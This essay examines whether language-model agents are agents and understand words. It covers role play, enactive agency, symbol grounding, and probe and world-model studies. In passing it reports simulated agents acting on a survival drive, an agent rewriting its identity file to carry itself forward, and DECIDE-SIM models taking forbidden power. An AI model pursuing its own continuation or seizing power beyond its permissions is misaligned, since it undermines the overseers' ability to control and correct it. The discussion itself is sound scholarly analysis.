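Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds offer another reading in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A model continues text in the manner of a character, and the beliefs and desires belong to that character, as Hamlet's belong to Hamlet. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers questions about it. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the object may change, though it will still fit the earlier answers. This can happen because the chatbot never chose an object and was only playing a character who had.

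Supporters of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a harness removes this problem. If the harness has the model write down an object at the start and includes that note in every later prompt, the answer should stay the same. The role-play paper describes a model without such a store, while the argument for agency is about the whole system. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, also distinguishes the bare model from the system built around it. He says readers have wrongly taken him for a reductionist. His point was that we normally use "belief" for living, active creatures, so applying it to something completely passive stretches the word too far. A program that acts in a world for weeks is less passive, so the word may fit it better.

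A second reply concerns acting. A human actor who plays a murderer has other desires, such as getting home after the show, and these explain why the murder isn't real. If a model has no desires apart from those of its characters, there is nothing to contrast the performance with. But this may only show that acting is an imperfect comparison, and it doesn't make the character's desires the model's.

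Behaviour in the survival studies changed with the wording, which supports the role-play reading. The choice of reading matters less for safety, since Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds warn that a system playing a character with a survival instinct could do as much harm as a person who was really under threat. Under either reading, the reader of sami's essays, the guard of a computer network and the neighbour on the grid all have to deal with the systems' actions.

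### Goals that someone else supplied

Isabella wanted to hold a party because Park and colleagues wrote that intention into her starting memories, which raises the question of whether the goal was ever hers.

The origin of a goal can't settle the matter on its own. People get many of their desires from parents, employers and advertisements, and an employee can sincerely pursue a target that a manager chose. What happens to the goal afterwards seems to matter more. An employee can weigh the target against other aims, object to it or resign. Isabella had other plans for the day, but the prompt gave her no reason to question the party, and a single edit to her memory stream could have replaced it with a different goal.

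Barandiaran and colleagues also allow goals from outside, such as social norms, which they write may not originate in the individual. But they say the individual adopts these norms, succeeds or fails by them, and is changed by the result. If nobody had come to Isabella's party, the harness would have added some disappointing observations to her memory stream, but she would have been just as able to continue the next day.

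The main disagreement is over what makes a goal a system's own. On the functional view, a goal belongs to a system if it guides what the system does. On the enactive view, which explains mind through the activity of self-maintaining living systems, something must also be at stake for the system when it fails. Better planning or a longer memory could strengthen the case for agency on the functional view without affecting the case on the enactive view.

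### The enactive argument against agency

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, apply the enactive view to language. They reject the assumption that a language is a complete thing whose essential features a model could capture. On their account, using language is something people do together, and it requires embodiment, participation and precariousness. Speakers have bodies with histories, they adjust to each other as they talk, and the conversation can go wrong in ways that affect them. They argue that language models lack all three and so aren't linguistic agents in the way humans are.

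Barandiaran and Almendros reach a similar conclusion by applying the 2009 conditions to ChatGPT.

A language model fails the condition of individuality because people, rather than its own activity, build and maintain it. It is also hard to say what the individual would be. Candidates include the text being processed, the network that transforms the text, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing.

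A language model fails the condition of normativity because its developers chose the function that its training minimised, and nothing threatens it if an answer is wrong. Models with reasoning training can detect their own mistakes unprompted, so Barandiaran and Almendros go too far in saying that a model never does so unless someone prompts it to look. Their broader point still holds, because the mistake has no consequences for the model.

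ChatGPT partly meets the condition of asymmetry. It responds to prompts and doesn't start anything by itself, but each word it produces becomes input for the next, and in an agent's harness its plans and notes shape later prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Leonard is plainly an agent, so relying on external memory doesn't rule out agency. He also has a body and a life he can lose, which the researchers say the model lacks.

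They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", or a library that talks, but they don't conclude that language models are trivial. ChatGPT can carry out tasks that have the structure of purposeful action, because both its training text and its later training came from people with purposes.

### Does an energy supply change the verdict?

Unlike ChatGPT, Agent0 has an energy supply that it can exhaust. Barandiaran and colleagues say that an ideal definition of agency would apply to a simulation even if nobody knew what its variables stood for. To apply that standard to Agent0, we could delete the words "energy", "food" and "death" from its program and look only at how its variables depend on one another.

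Agent0 has a number that falls at every step and sometimes rises by 50. As long as the number stays above a limit, the program keeps calling a language model, whose outputs help determine when the number rises. The number and the calls form a very small network of processes that support each other, so Agent0 seems to meet a minimal version of the definition.

An enactivist could make two objections. The first is that the dependence rests on one line of the harness. If a programmer deletes that line, the calls continue at any energy level, and the model works exactly as before. A bacterium has no such line, because running out of energy is itself the failure of the processes that keep it together. A defender of Agent0 could answer that the rules of a simulation are its physics, and that a bacterium also depends on laws of chemistry it didn't make. This answer has some force, but the rule in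 Agent0's world applies to a label attached to the agent, while nothing that produces its decisions wears out.

The second objection seems stronger. Barandiaran and colleagues add in a note that the regulation must come from the system as a whole, not from a part that works as a central controller with a fixed norm. In Agent0, a language model with fixed weights makes every decision, and the same model decides for all the other agents.

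Masumori and colleagues designed OpenLife to come closer to the 2009 conditions, which they use as their standard. They describe today's coding agents as sophisticated automation because people define the agents' tasks. They removed a clause against self-preservation from the software they built on. They also let each agent rewrite the files that describe its identity and how it should act, which the harness loads every time it wakes the agent. After the costly nights of constant waking, one agent chose the name sami and rewrote its file around the greeting "To the next self who wakes up".

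An agent takes some part in producing itself when it writes the text that the harness will use to reconstruct it. But the files can't run without the model, the harness and the allowance, all of which people supply. Masumori and colleagues don't claim that their agents are fully autonomous.

### Synthetic linguistic agency

Chen and Chen turned Birhane and McGann's requirements into a checklist for artificial systems:

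```
SLA(x) = embodiment(x) and linguistic participation(x) and precariousness(x)
```

Embodiment, linguistic participation and precariousness must all hold within the same continuing individual. Embodiment means it has a lasting state of its own, such as a position or energy level, that limits what it can do and changes in response to its actions. Linguistic participation means it and a partner respond to each other's words or signs in ways that alter what they do later. Precariousness means its ability to continue can fail, depends partly on what it does, and affects its later behaviour.

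They classified several kinds of system. "No" includes systems that meet a condition only in part.

| System | Embodiment | Participation | Precariousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that keeps no state | No | No | No |
| Personal assistant with lasting memory | No | Yes | No |
| News recommender that learns from clicks | No | Yes | No |
| SayCan's kitchen robot | Yes | No | No |
| Agents with only a homeostatic drive | Yes | No | Yes |
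| Conversational agents with a body | Yes | Yes | No |
| Six published simulations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six are Masumori and Ikegami's grid, DECIDE-SIM, the besieged town of *Survival Games*, and Yoshida and Man's agents with outward expressions. The other two are simulations from 2026. Birhane and McGann were wrong about what artificial systems can do if "linguistic agency" means here what they mean by it.

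There are good reasons to think it means something weaker. Yoshida and Man's agents don't use words, and an agent can't choose what its five-number "expression" shows, so the expression is more like a blush than a remark. Chen and Chen count a bodily signal as linguistic if one participant produces it as an expression and another interprets it as one, but it is unclear what "as an expression" adds if an automatic signal qualifies.

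A system made of a few written rules could probably meet the checklist too. For example, a Sugarscape agent could raise a flag when its sugar is low. Neighbours with plenty of sugar would give it some, and each agent would remember who helped it and stay near them. Such an agent has a position and a sugar supply. Its signal changes what others do, and their response changes what it does next. Low sugar changes its behaviour, and it dies if its sugar runs out. Either this agent has linguistic agency, in which case the term no longer describes what Birhane and McGann thought chatbots lacked, or the checklist needs another condition.

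The classification of precariousness also looks inconsistent. Chen and Chen exclude an escape-room game in which an agent can die, because the same roles and their shared history continue into the next game. But Yoshida and Man's networks learn over many episodes, and a network that runs out of energy in one episode starts the next with a fresh supply. In one of the 2026 simulations, other agents can revive an agent that has lost all its health.

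For most of the six systems, the evidence that the danger affects behaviour is also indirect. Chen and Chen changed the health of their own Embodied Mortal Agent and measured the effect on its choices, but they classified the published systems from reports of how they were built and behaved. In some of those reports, the link between danger and behaviour seems weak. The robots in *Survival Games* starved while food remained, and several DECIDE-SIM models took nearly as much forbidden power when they had plenty as when they were short of it.

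Chen and Chen accept part of this criticism. They say that a system that produced itself and generated its own norms would be a stronger case, but that their target is different. The checklist is useful for comparing designs because it shows which connection a system lacks. SayCan's robot, for example, has a body but no continuing exchange with the person giving orders. The checklist doesn't show that a simulation has goals of its own, because it omits the 2009 requirement that would decide this.

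### Four hard cases

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to the same examples. Most of these verdicts follow from the definitions, not from anything their authors wrote about the examples.

| Case | Intentional stance | Adapts to new consequences | Stored beliefs and desires | 2009 conditions | Synthetic linguistic agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely an agent | No agent | Probably no agent | No agent | No agent |
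| Script that behaves identically | Same verdict as the original | Same, if it also matches under new rules | Depends on what is inside | No agent | Same verdict as the original |
| One model running two rivals | Two agents | Two agents | Two agents | No agent | Two agents |
| Agent restored from a backup | The same agent, in effect | Still an agent | As much the same agent as its records make it | No agent | Unclear |

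A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at 20 degrees, but we can predict this just as well from its design. Dennett saw a gradual increase in how much we can learn from the intentional stance, with no sharp line between a thermostat and a system with real beliefs. Kenton and colleagues give a clearer answer by testing whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on as the temperature fell. A designer who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently, so the adapting system is the designer and thermostat together.

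How a scripted character compares with Agent0 depends on what "identical" behaviour means. A script that replays one of Agent0's runs matches it only until someone moves the food. It would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, and a body swap would also reveal the difference, because the script's moves wouldn't change with its energy. No test of behaviour could distinguish Agent0 from a table that lists its reply to every possible prompt, so on Dennett's account the two have the same beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument depends on the internal workings, and it is doubtful that entries in a table guide one another as beliefs do. Barandiaran and colleagues also consider evidence about mechanisms much stronger than evidence from behaviour, but on their account neither system is an agent, because neither maintains itself.

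The third case is Masumori and Ikegami's two-agent test, where GPT-4o controlled both the attacker and its victim. If the model is the agent, then a single agent had the goals of killing and of avoiding being killed in the same encounter. It makes more sense to count two agents, each with its own notes, energy and position, and most of the accounts allow this. On the role-play reading, one author wrote both parts. On the 2009 account, the case shows why individuality matters. The harness separates the two characters by storing their data under different names, so the programmer set the boundary between them, as with the boundary of the workplace.

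For the fourth case, suppose that Agent0 starves at step 200 and a researcher restores the file saved at step 190. The intentional stance works as well for predicting the restored agent as it did for the original, and the agent's records up to step 190 are intact, so neither Dennett nor Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need to say that much has happened beyond the loss of ten steps. Restoring the file twice would raise the same problem as copying John Lin's memory stream.

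Barandiaran and colleagues write that a frozen snapshot of a system is only a picture of a dead organisation, because an agent consists of processes that must keep going. Agent0's file can sit on a disk for ten years without losing anything, which suggests that its processes never depended on each other the way a cell's do.

Freezing alone can't settle whether something is an agent, though, because biologists store bacteria in freezers for years, and the cells swim towards food again after thawing. But a thawed bacterium is the same piece of matter, which the cold may have damaged, while a restored file is a perfect copy and can exist in any number. The harness restores the OpenLife agents from files every time they wake.

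The backup is most problematic for synthetic linguistic agency, because precariousness is one of its three conditions. Chen and Chen cite a distinction by Christov-Moore and colleagues between ordinary episode endings, after which the agent is reset, and mortal ones, after which nothing can bring it back. They intend their own agent to be mortal, but in their experiments they saved each adult agent and ran several different futures from the same file, some of which ended in death. The agent was mortal within each run, but the saved file was unharmed, so whether a death was final depended on whether the researchers chose to load the file again, a choice the agent could not affect.

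## Understanding: whether acting in a world gives words their meaning

A bacterium meets the 2009 conditions for agency without knowing any words. Language-model agents use words fluently, but people disagree about whether they know what the words mean.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three claims as one. Suppose an agent in Minecraft asks its neighbour for a pickaxe, the tool for digging stone.

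| Claim | What it amounts to for "pickaxe" |
|---|---|
| The agent uses the word successfully | It asks for a pickaxe, gets one and digs stone with it |
| The agent has a world model | It can predict that a pickaxe will yield stone and a bare hand won't |
| The agent knows what the word means | The word is about pickaxes for the agent itself, not only for people who read its messages |

An agent can use a word successfully without a world model. If the prompt lists "pickaxe" among the items needed for a task, the agent can copy the word into a request without being able to predict what the tool does. Whether use and prediction together amount to knowing a word's meaning is a much older dispute.

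### A dictionary, a room and an octopus

Grounding is the connection between a symbol and what it stands for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could have meaning for the machine itself. He imagined trying to learn Chinese as a first language using only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more characters, never to the things they stand for, such as a horse or a river.

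Harnad thought machines could escape this problem. He proposed tying some basic symbols to what a system's sensors detect, such as the features that distinguish horses from other animals, and building the other symbols from these basic ones.

The philosopher John Searle had been more pessimistic. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back answers that look like a native speaker's. Searle argued that the person still understands no Chinese, and that a computer running a program does nothing more than the person.

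In the robot reply, some critics argued that a computer inside a robot would be different because it could see and handle the things it talked about. Searle answered that they had already conceded his point by adding a causal connection to the world on top of the program. He then imagined his room inside the robot's head. Some of the Chinese symbols come in from a camera, and some that go out move the robot's limbs. The person inside can't tell which symbols these are and understands no more than before.

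In Voyager, GPT-4 is in much the same position as that person, since it receives and returns only text. But Searle's answer depends on what the person knows, while his critics were talking about the whole robot. An animal may see a horse even though none of its nerve cells knows that it is helping the animal do so.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller brought the dispute to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two castaways on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in one castaway's place. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, and they argue that nobody could learn this relation from the signals alone. They predicted that the octopus, which has never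 seen a coconut, would fail if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult.

Contrary to that prediction, language models often give plausible replies to such questions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They therefore retell the story with an octopus whose answers might never arouse suspicion. The question about meaning remains, because this octopus still knows only signals. Unlike an agent in a simulated world, it also never finds out what its words led to, such as whether anyone's catapult worked.

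### Does a virtual world supply the missing connection?

An essay about Project Sid, The Transmitter's *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*, answers that it does. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A language model trained on text knows words only through other words. The people who read its output connect them to things.
2. Project Sid joins such a model to a character that moves around and pursues goals in Minecraft.
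3. The model's words are now connected to objects and events in that world.
4. An agent whose words are connected to its world in this way knows what they mean.
5. So when one agent asks another for a pickaxe, both know what "pickaxe" refers to.

The conclusion is easier to defend because it concerns only virtual pickaxes. People can refer to the pieces in a computer chess game, so the lack of physical objects doesn't by itself prevent reference.

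The step from connection to knowledge is harder to accept. Searle would reject it, since his robot has the connection too and, in his view, still understands nothing. SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd developed at MIT from 1968, raises another difficulty. It followed typed instructions to move virtual blocks, and its code tied words such as "red" and "block" to features of those objects. If a connection to a virtual world is enough, SHRDLU knew what "block" meant half a century ago. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière use it as their standard example of symbolic AI, the kind of system that worried Harnad. A supporter of the essay could accept that SHRDLU understood a few words, or explain what a language model adds.

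The connection may also be weaker than the essay suggests. In Voyager, GPT-4 reads the character's inventory as text, and the word "pickaxe" appears because someone gave the item that name in the software. GPT-4 never has to recognise a pickaxe, so it goes from words to more words, as in Harnad's dictionary.

This objection is right about recognition, because the simulator sorts things into kinds for the model. But unlike a dictionary, which stays the same whatever its reader does, the text in Voyager's prompt depends on what the character has, and what GPT-4 writes can change that. The game can also change what GPT-4 writes, as the error message about the acacia axe did. Labelled text therefore gives the model a causal connection to the game in both directions.

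SIMA 2 has to do that sorting itself, because it gets a picture of the screen instead of a list of objects. An earlier experiment, described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, shows more clearly how an agent can learn a word this way. In 2020, Felix Hill and colleagues trained an agent in a three-dimensional virtual room. As the agent explored, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax" whenever it looked directly at an object. The researchers then moved everything around and told it to pick up a dax. During training, they rewarded it for picking up the right object. After training, it could learn a new name from a single exposure and act on it immediately, even though there was no text about daxes for it to recall.

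Adding pictures still doesn't meet Searle's objection, since a camera image reaches a computer as a list of numbers. Pictures also don't guarantee contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that trains on recordings of everything millions of people have ever seen, heard and done. The model would link the word "football" to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a language model, it would be trained to predict the next piece of a recording that other beings produced.

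### How a vector might refer to something

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the modern version of Harnad's question the vector grounding problem, because language models compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. They distinguish five things researchers mean by "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What the word "dog" is connected to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Stored sights, sounds and movements |
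| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | A shared interpretation that two speakers have worked out |
| Epistemic | Facts in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding connects words to things in the world, because the other four kinds connect one representation to another and don't explain how any representation comes to be about dogs. This also counts against Harnad's own solution, since he would still need to explain how a stored image of a dog comes to be about dogs.

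They then borrow two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. A state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution or learning must also have given it the job of carrying that information. Smoke has no such job, so it isn't in error when there is no fire. Certain cells in the visual cortex do have the job of detecting edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

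On this account, a model trained on text can meet the information condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because what they read and hear originally comes from people who have. Text about pickaxes likewise originally comes from people who have used them or played Minecraft.

The history condition is harder to meet because next-word predictions are judged against text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main answer is that people later train the model by ranking its answers, partly for truthfulness, which depends on how the world is. This training preserves internal states that help the model give true answers, and those states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts.

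One weakness is that the people who rank the answers reward what they believe to be true. A false answer that convinces them earns the same reward as a true one, so it isn't obvious whether the training selects for matching the facts or the raters' beliefs. An agent rewarded for picking up the dax avoids this problem, at least if the program correctly detects whether it did.

Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that SayCan's kitchen robot gives its language model any new grounding, because nobody trained the model on whether the robot's actions succeeded. The same reasoning applies to a model with fixed weights in Minecraft. If its vectors for "pickaxe" refer to anything, they already did before anyone connected it to the game. On this view, The Transmitter's essay is probably wrong that the model had only words to begin with, and also wrong that the virtual world gave those words meaning.

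SIMA 2 and the models trained with early experience are better candidates, because the results of their actions shaped their weights. In a 2026 blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent robot models trained on images, movements and instructions together.

They also ask which part of an agent would have the meanings: the model, the whole harness, or a loop that runs over time. In Voyager, for example, the harness kept programs based on whether they succeeded, but GPT-4's weights never changed. If selection by success matters, the program library might be a better place to look for meanings than GPT-4.

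Some critics think the approach's starting point is wrong. Commenting on the post, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes don't change this. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, pointed out that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. The account can probably accommodate both objections, but only by making a weaker claim. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that representing something doesn't require understanding it, and they don't claim that an edge-detecting cell knows what an edge is.

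*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding shows if it isn't evidence of understanding. One fair answer is that it removes an argument against understanding. If a model's words can refer, then "it only has words" is no longer a sufficient reason to say that it understands nothing. But that doesn't give us a reason to think it does understand. Even the more modest claim that its words can refer is disputed, and Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, considers the vector grounding problem unsolved.

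### What "hunger" means without needing food

Kadambi and colleagues argue that understanding words also requires a body with internal states. They write that models "parse 'hunger' without ever knowing need". In their view, people draw on bodily experience when they use language. Hearing "Where is the salt?" at dinner, for example, brings to mind where your hand is, how to pick up a salt shaker and what the speaker wants. Words such as "grasp" also engage brain circuits involved in the movements they describe.

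This is evidence about how people understand words, but it doesn't show that there is no other way to understand them. People blind from birth use colour words sensibly and know that ripe tomatoes are red. They do seem to be missing something about red, and a model is probably missing something similar about "hunger". We can divide the word's meaning into what hunger feels like and what follows from being hungry, such as looking for food, and text teaches a good deal of the second.

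An energy variable would fill only a small part of the gap. Agent0 could learn from its own notes that 20 units of energy don't last long, which ties "hungry" to something in its situation, but it would still read the shortage as a number in a prompt. None of these arguments or experiments settles whether any such system is conscious.

### Looking for a world model inside the network

A world model is easier to test for than meaning. One method is to train a second, usually very simple, program called a probe to predict the state of the world from the activity inside a network. If the probe's predictions are accurate on new examples, the network's activity contains information about that state.

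Othello-GPT is the standard case. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board. Probes could still recover the position of the discs from the model's activity. When researchers altered this activity to correspond to a different position, the model's choice of moves changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe alone, because it shows that the model uses the information.

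Language models trained on ordinary text also encode some geography. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which probes predicted the coordinates of cities and countries better than chance, and did better with larger models. But they acknowledge that a match in structure isn't enough for reference, because with a little ingenuity you can find a mapping between almost any two sets of things.

Probe results also depend on what the researcher looks for. On Othello, probes for whether a disc was black or white gave different results from probes for whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was. And a probe that recovers the current position doesn't show that the network can predict how an action will change that position.

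### A theorem about capable agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned how its world works, however it was built or trained.

The world has a fixed, finite set of states, and its rules don't change over time. The agent sees the state completely, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's chance of achieving each goal only has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

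The proof uses the agent's choices to work out the probabilities in its world. In an invented example, a lever sometimes opens a gate, and you want to know how often without pulling it yourself. You tell the agent it can succeed in one of two ways, if the gate opens at most k times in ten pulls or if it opens more than k times, and that its first action must commit it to one of them. A capable agent chooses the more likely outcome. You repeat the offer for each k from 0 to 9. If the agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 6 and "at most k" from k = 7, the gate probably opens about 70% of the time.

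With longer goals, the estimate becomes more precise. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

```
|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]
```

For an outcome with a probability of 0.5 and an agent with a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 when goals have 51 subgoals and 0.03 when they have 501. With only two subgoals the limit is 0.75, which is uninformative because an estimate of that probability can't be off by more than 0.5.

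A second theorem covers agents that care only about the result of their next action. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing any probabilities, because picking the more likely of two immediate outcomes only requires knowing which action is best, not how good that action is. World models become necessary when goals take several steps.

The researchers also ran a small experiment in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. They still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

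The theorem is less helpful for the agents in Minecraft or Pokémon because they see only part of their world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to such agents and to less general ones. But neither theorem implies much about an agent unless it is competent at the relevant goals, and an agent that circles a gym for 8,000 steps may not be competent enough.

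The theorem also concerns the agent's whole policy, which for a language-model agent includes the harness. If the harness supplies a map and a pathfinder, some of the world model may be in those and not in the language model. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

### Good predictions from a bad map

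A system can also predict very well with a world model that is badly wrong. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random has no model of the game, but its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are hardly ever full. A test that only counted legal moves would therefore give it a nearly perfect score.

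They then trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models' next turn was possible nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. A probe seemed to find the taxi's current location in the models' internal activity. But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions had streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

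In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a model learned to predict the orbits of planets from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, explaining over 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance. They fitted formulas to the model's answers for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was

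```
force ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))
```

where m₁ is one of the two masses.

This test may be somewhat unfair. A planet much lighter than its sun follows nearly the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbits reveal little about the planet's mass, which the force depends on. A comparison program that recovered Newton's law had received the masses directly. But the missing information about mass doesn't easily explain the model's errors about distance, which can be calculated from the positions. Three of the five formulas leave out distance altogether.

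Their results on Othello complicate the probes' success. The researchers gave several kinds of network small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board, and looked at how the networks generalised. One score, with a maximum of 1, measured whether a network treated two lists of moves alike when they led to the same board. A second measured whether it told different boards apart. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 and 0.62 after training on 20 million games, and 0.71 and 0.84 without that training. In the four other kinds of network, training on games raised the first score and lowered the second.

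When trained networks were tested on reconstructing the game board, their reconstructions were often wrong but allowed the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently learned as much of the board as predicting moves requires, which is consistent with the finding that probes can recover much of it.

These results don't contradict the theorem. Predicting the next legal turn is a one-step goal, which doesn't require a world model. The taxi models handled long routes, but only of one kind, and their failure with detours suggests that they would not have met the theorem's standard on a wider range of goals. These were all small models trained on a single kind of data, so we can't assume that large language models have equally bad maps. An agent's success in the situations it trained for doesn't show that it has a good world model.

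### Changing the names and the rules

A language model is trained on a lot of text about Minecraft, so an agent that uses the model can use "pickaxe" correctly by recalling what players wrote. A researcher can find out what the agent has learned from its own world by making that world differ from the text.

| Change to the game | An agent that relies on recall | An agent that learns from this world |
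|---|---|---|
| The pickaxe is called a "dax" everywhere | Doesn't know what to ask for | Tries a dax, sees that it digs stone and asks for one next time |
| "Pickaxe" and "bread" trade names | Asks for a "pickaxe" to dig with and gets food | Learns to ask for "bread" |
| Only shovels can dig stone | Goes on making pickaxes | Switches to shovels |
| A new game has no instructions | Has little to go on | Works out the rules by acting |

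Renaming only the pickaxe would hardly test anything, because a model could still recognise the tool from the planks and sticks in its recipe. Invented words may also be harder for a model to process, whatever they stand for. Swapping the names of familiar objects avoids that problem, though people also find such swaps confusing. The most informative measurement is therefore how quickly the agent recovers after the names change, compared with an agent that gets no feedback.

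Some agents have already met such changes by accident. In Voyager, GPT-4 gave up on the acacia axe after an explicit report that the name referred to nothing in the game. Gemini had no such report about the Tea in Pokémon Blue and kept looking for it, since an item it hadn't found could always be somewhere else.

Experiments have had mixed results. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick showed language models a small grid made of text characters, with a few examples matching direction words to positions. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could apply the words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole world so that the words no longer matched their usual directions. But ReAct agents were sensitive to synonyms in their examples, which suggests that they relied partly on the wording.

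The detours in Manhattan and the questions about planetary forces are also changed-rule tests, and the models failed both. The 2025 orbit result is particularly striking because the model was trained further on correct forces and still didn't learn the law.

The strongest recent result in the other direction is GPT-6 Astra's success in 2026 at ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Even its lower score, with the Standard harness, is good evidence that a model can work out new rules by acting. Astra may still bring general ideas from other games, such as the idea that a level has an exit. The games consist of coloured cells without names, so a high score supports the claim about world models but does not test the claim about words.

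A combined test would add invented names for the objects in such a game. One agent would play and write a message about what it had learned, and a second agent would have to use the message in a rearranged level. If the second agent could fetch the right object with this message but not with one from a different game, the names would be carrying information about that world to the second agent. Searle would say that two people following rules in separate rooms could pass the same test without understanding the names.
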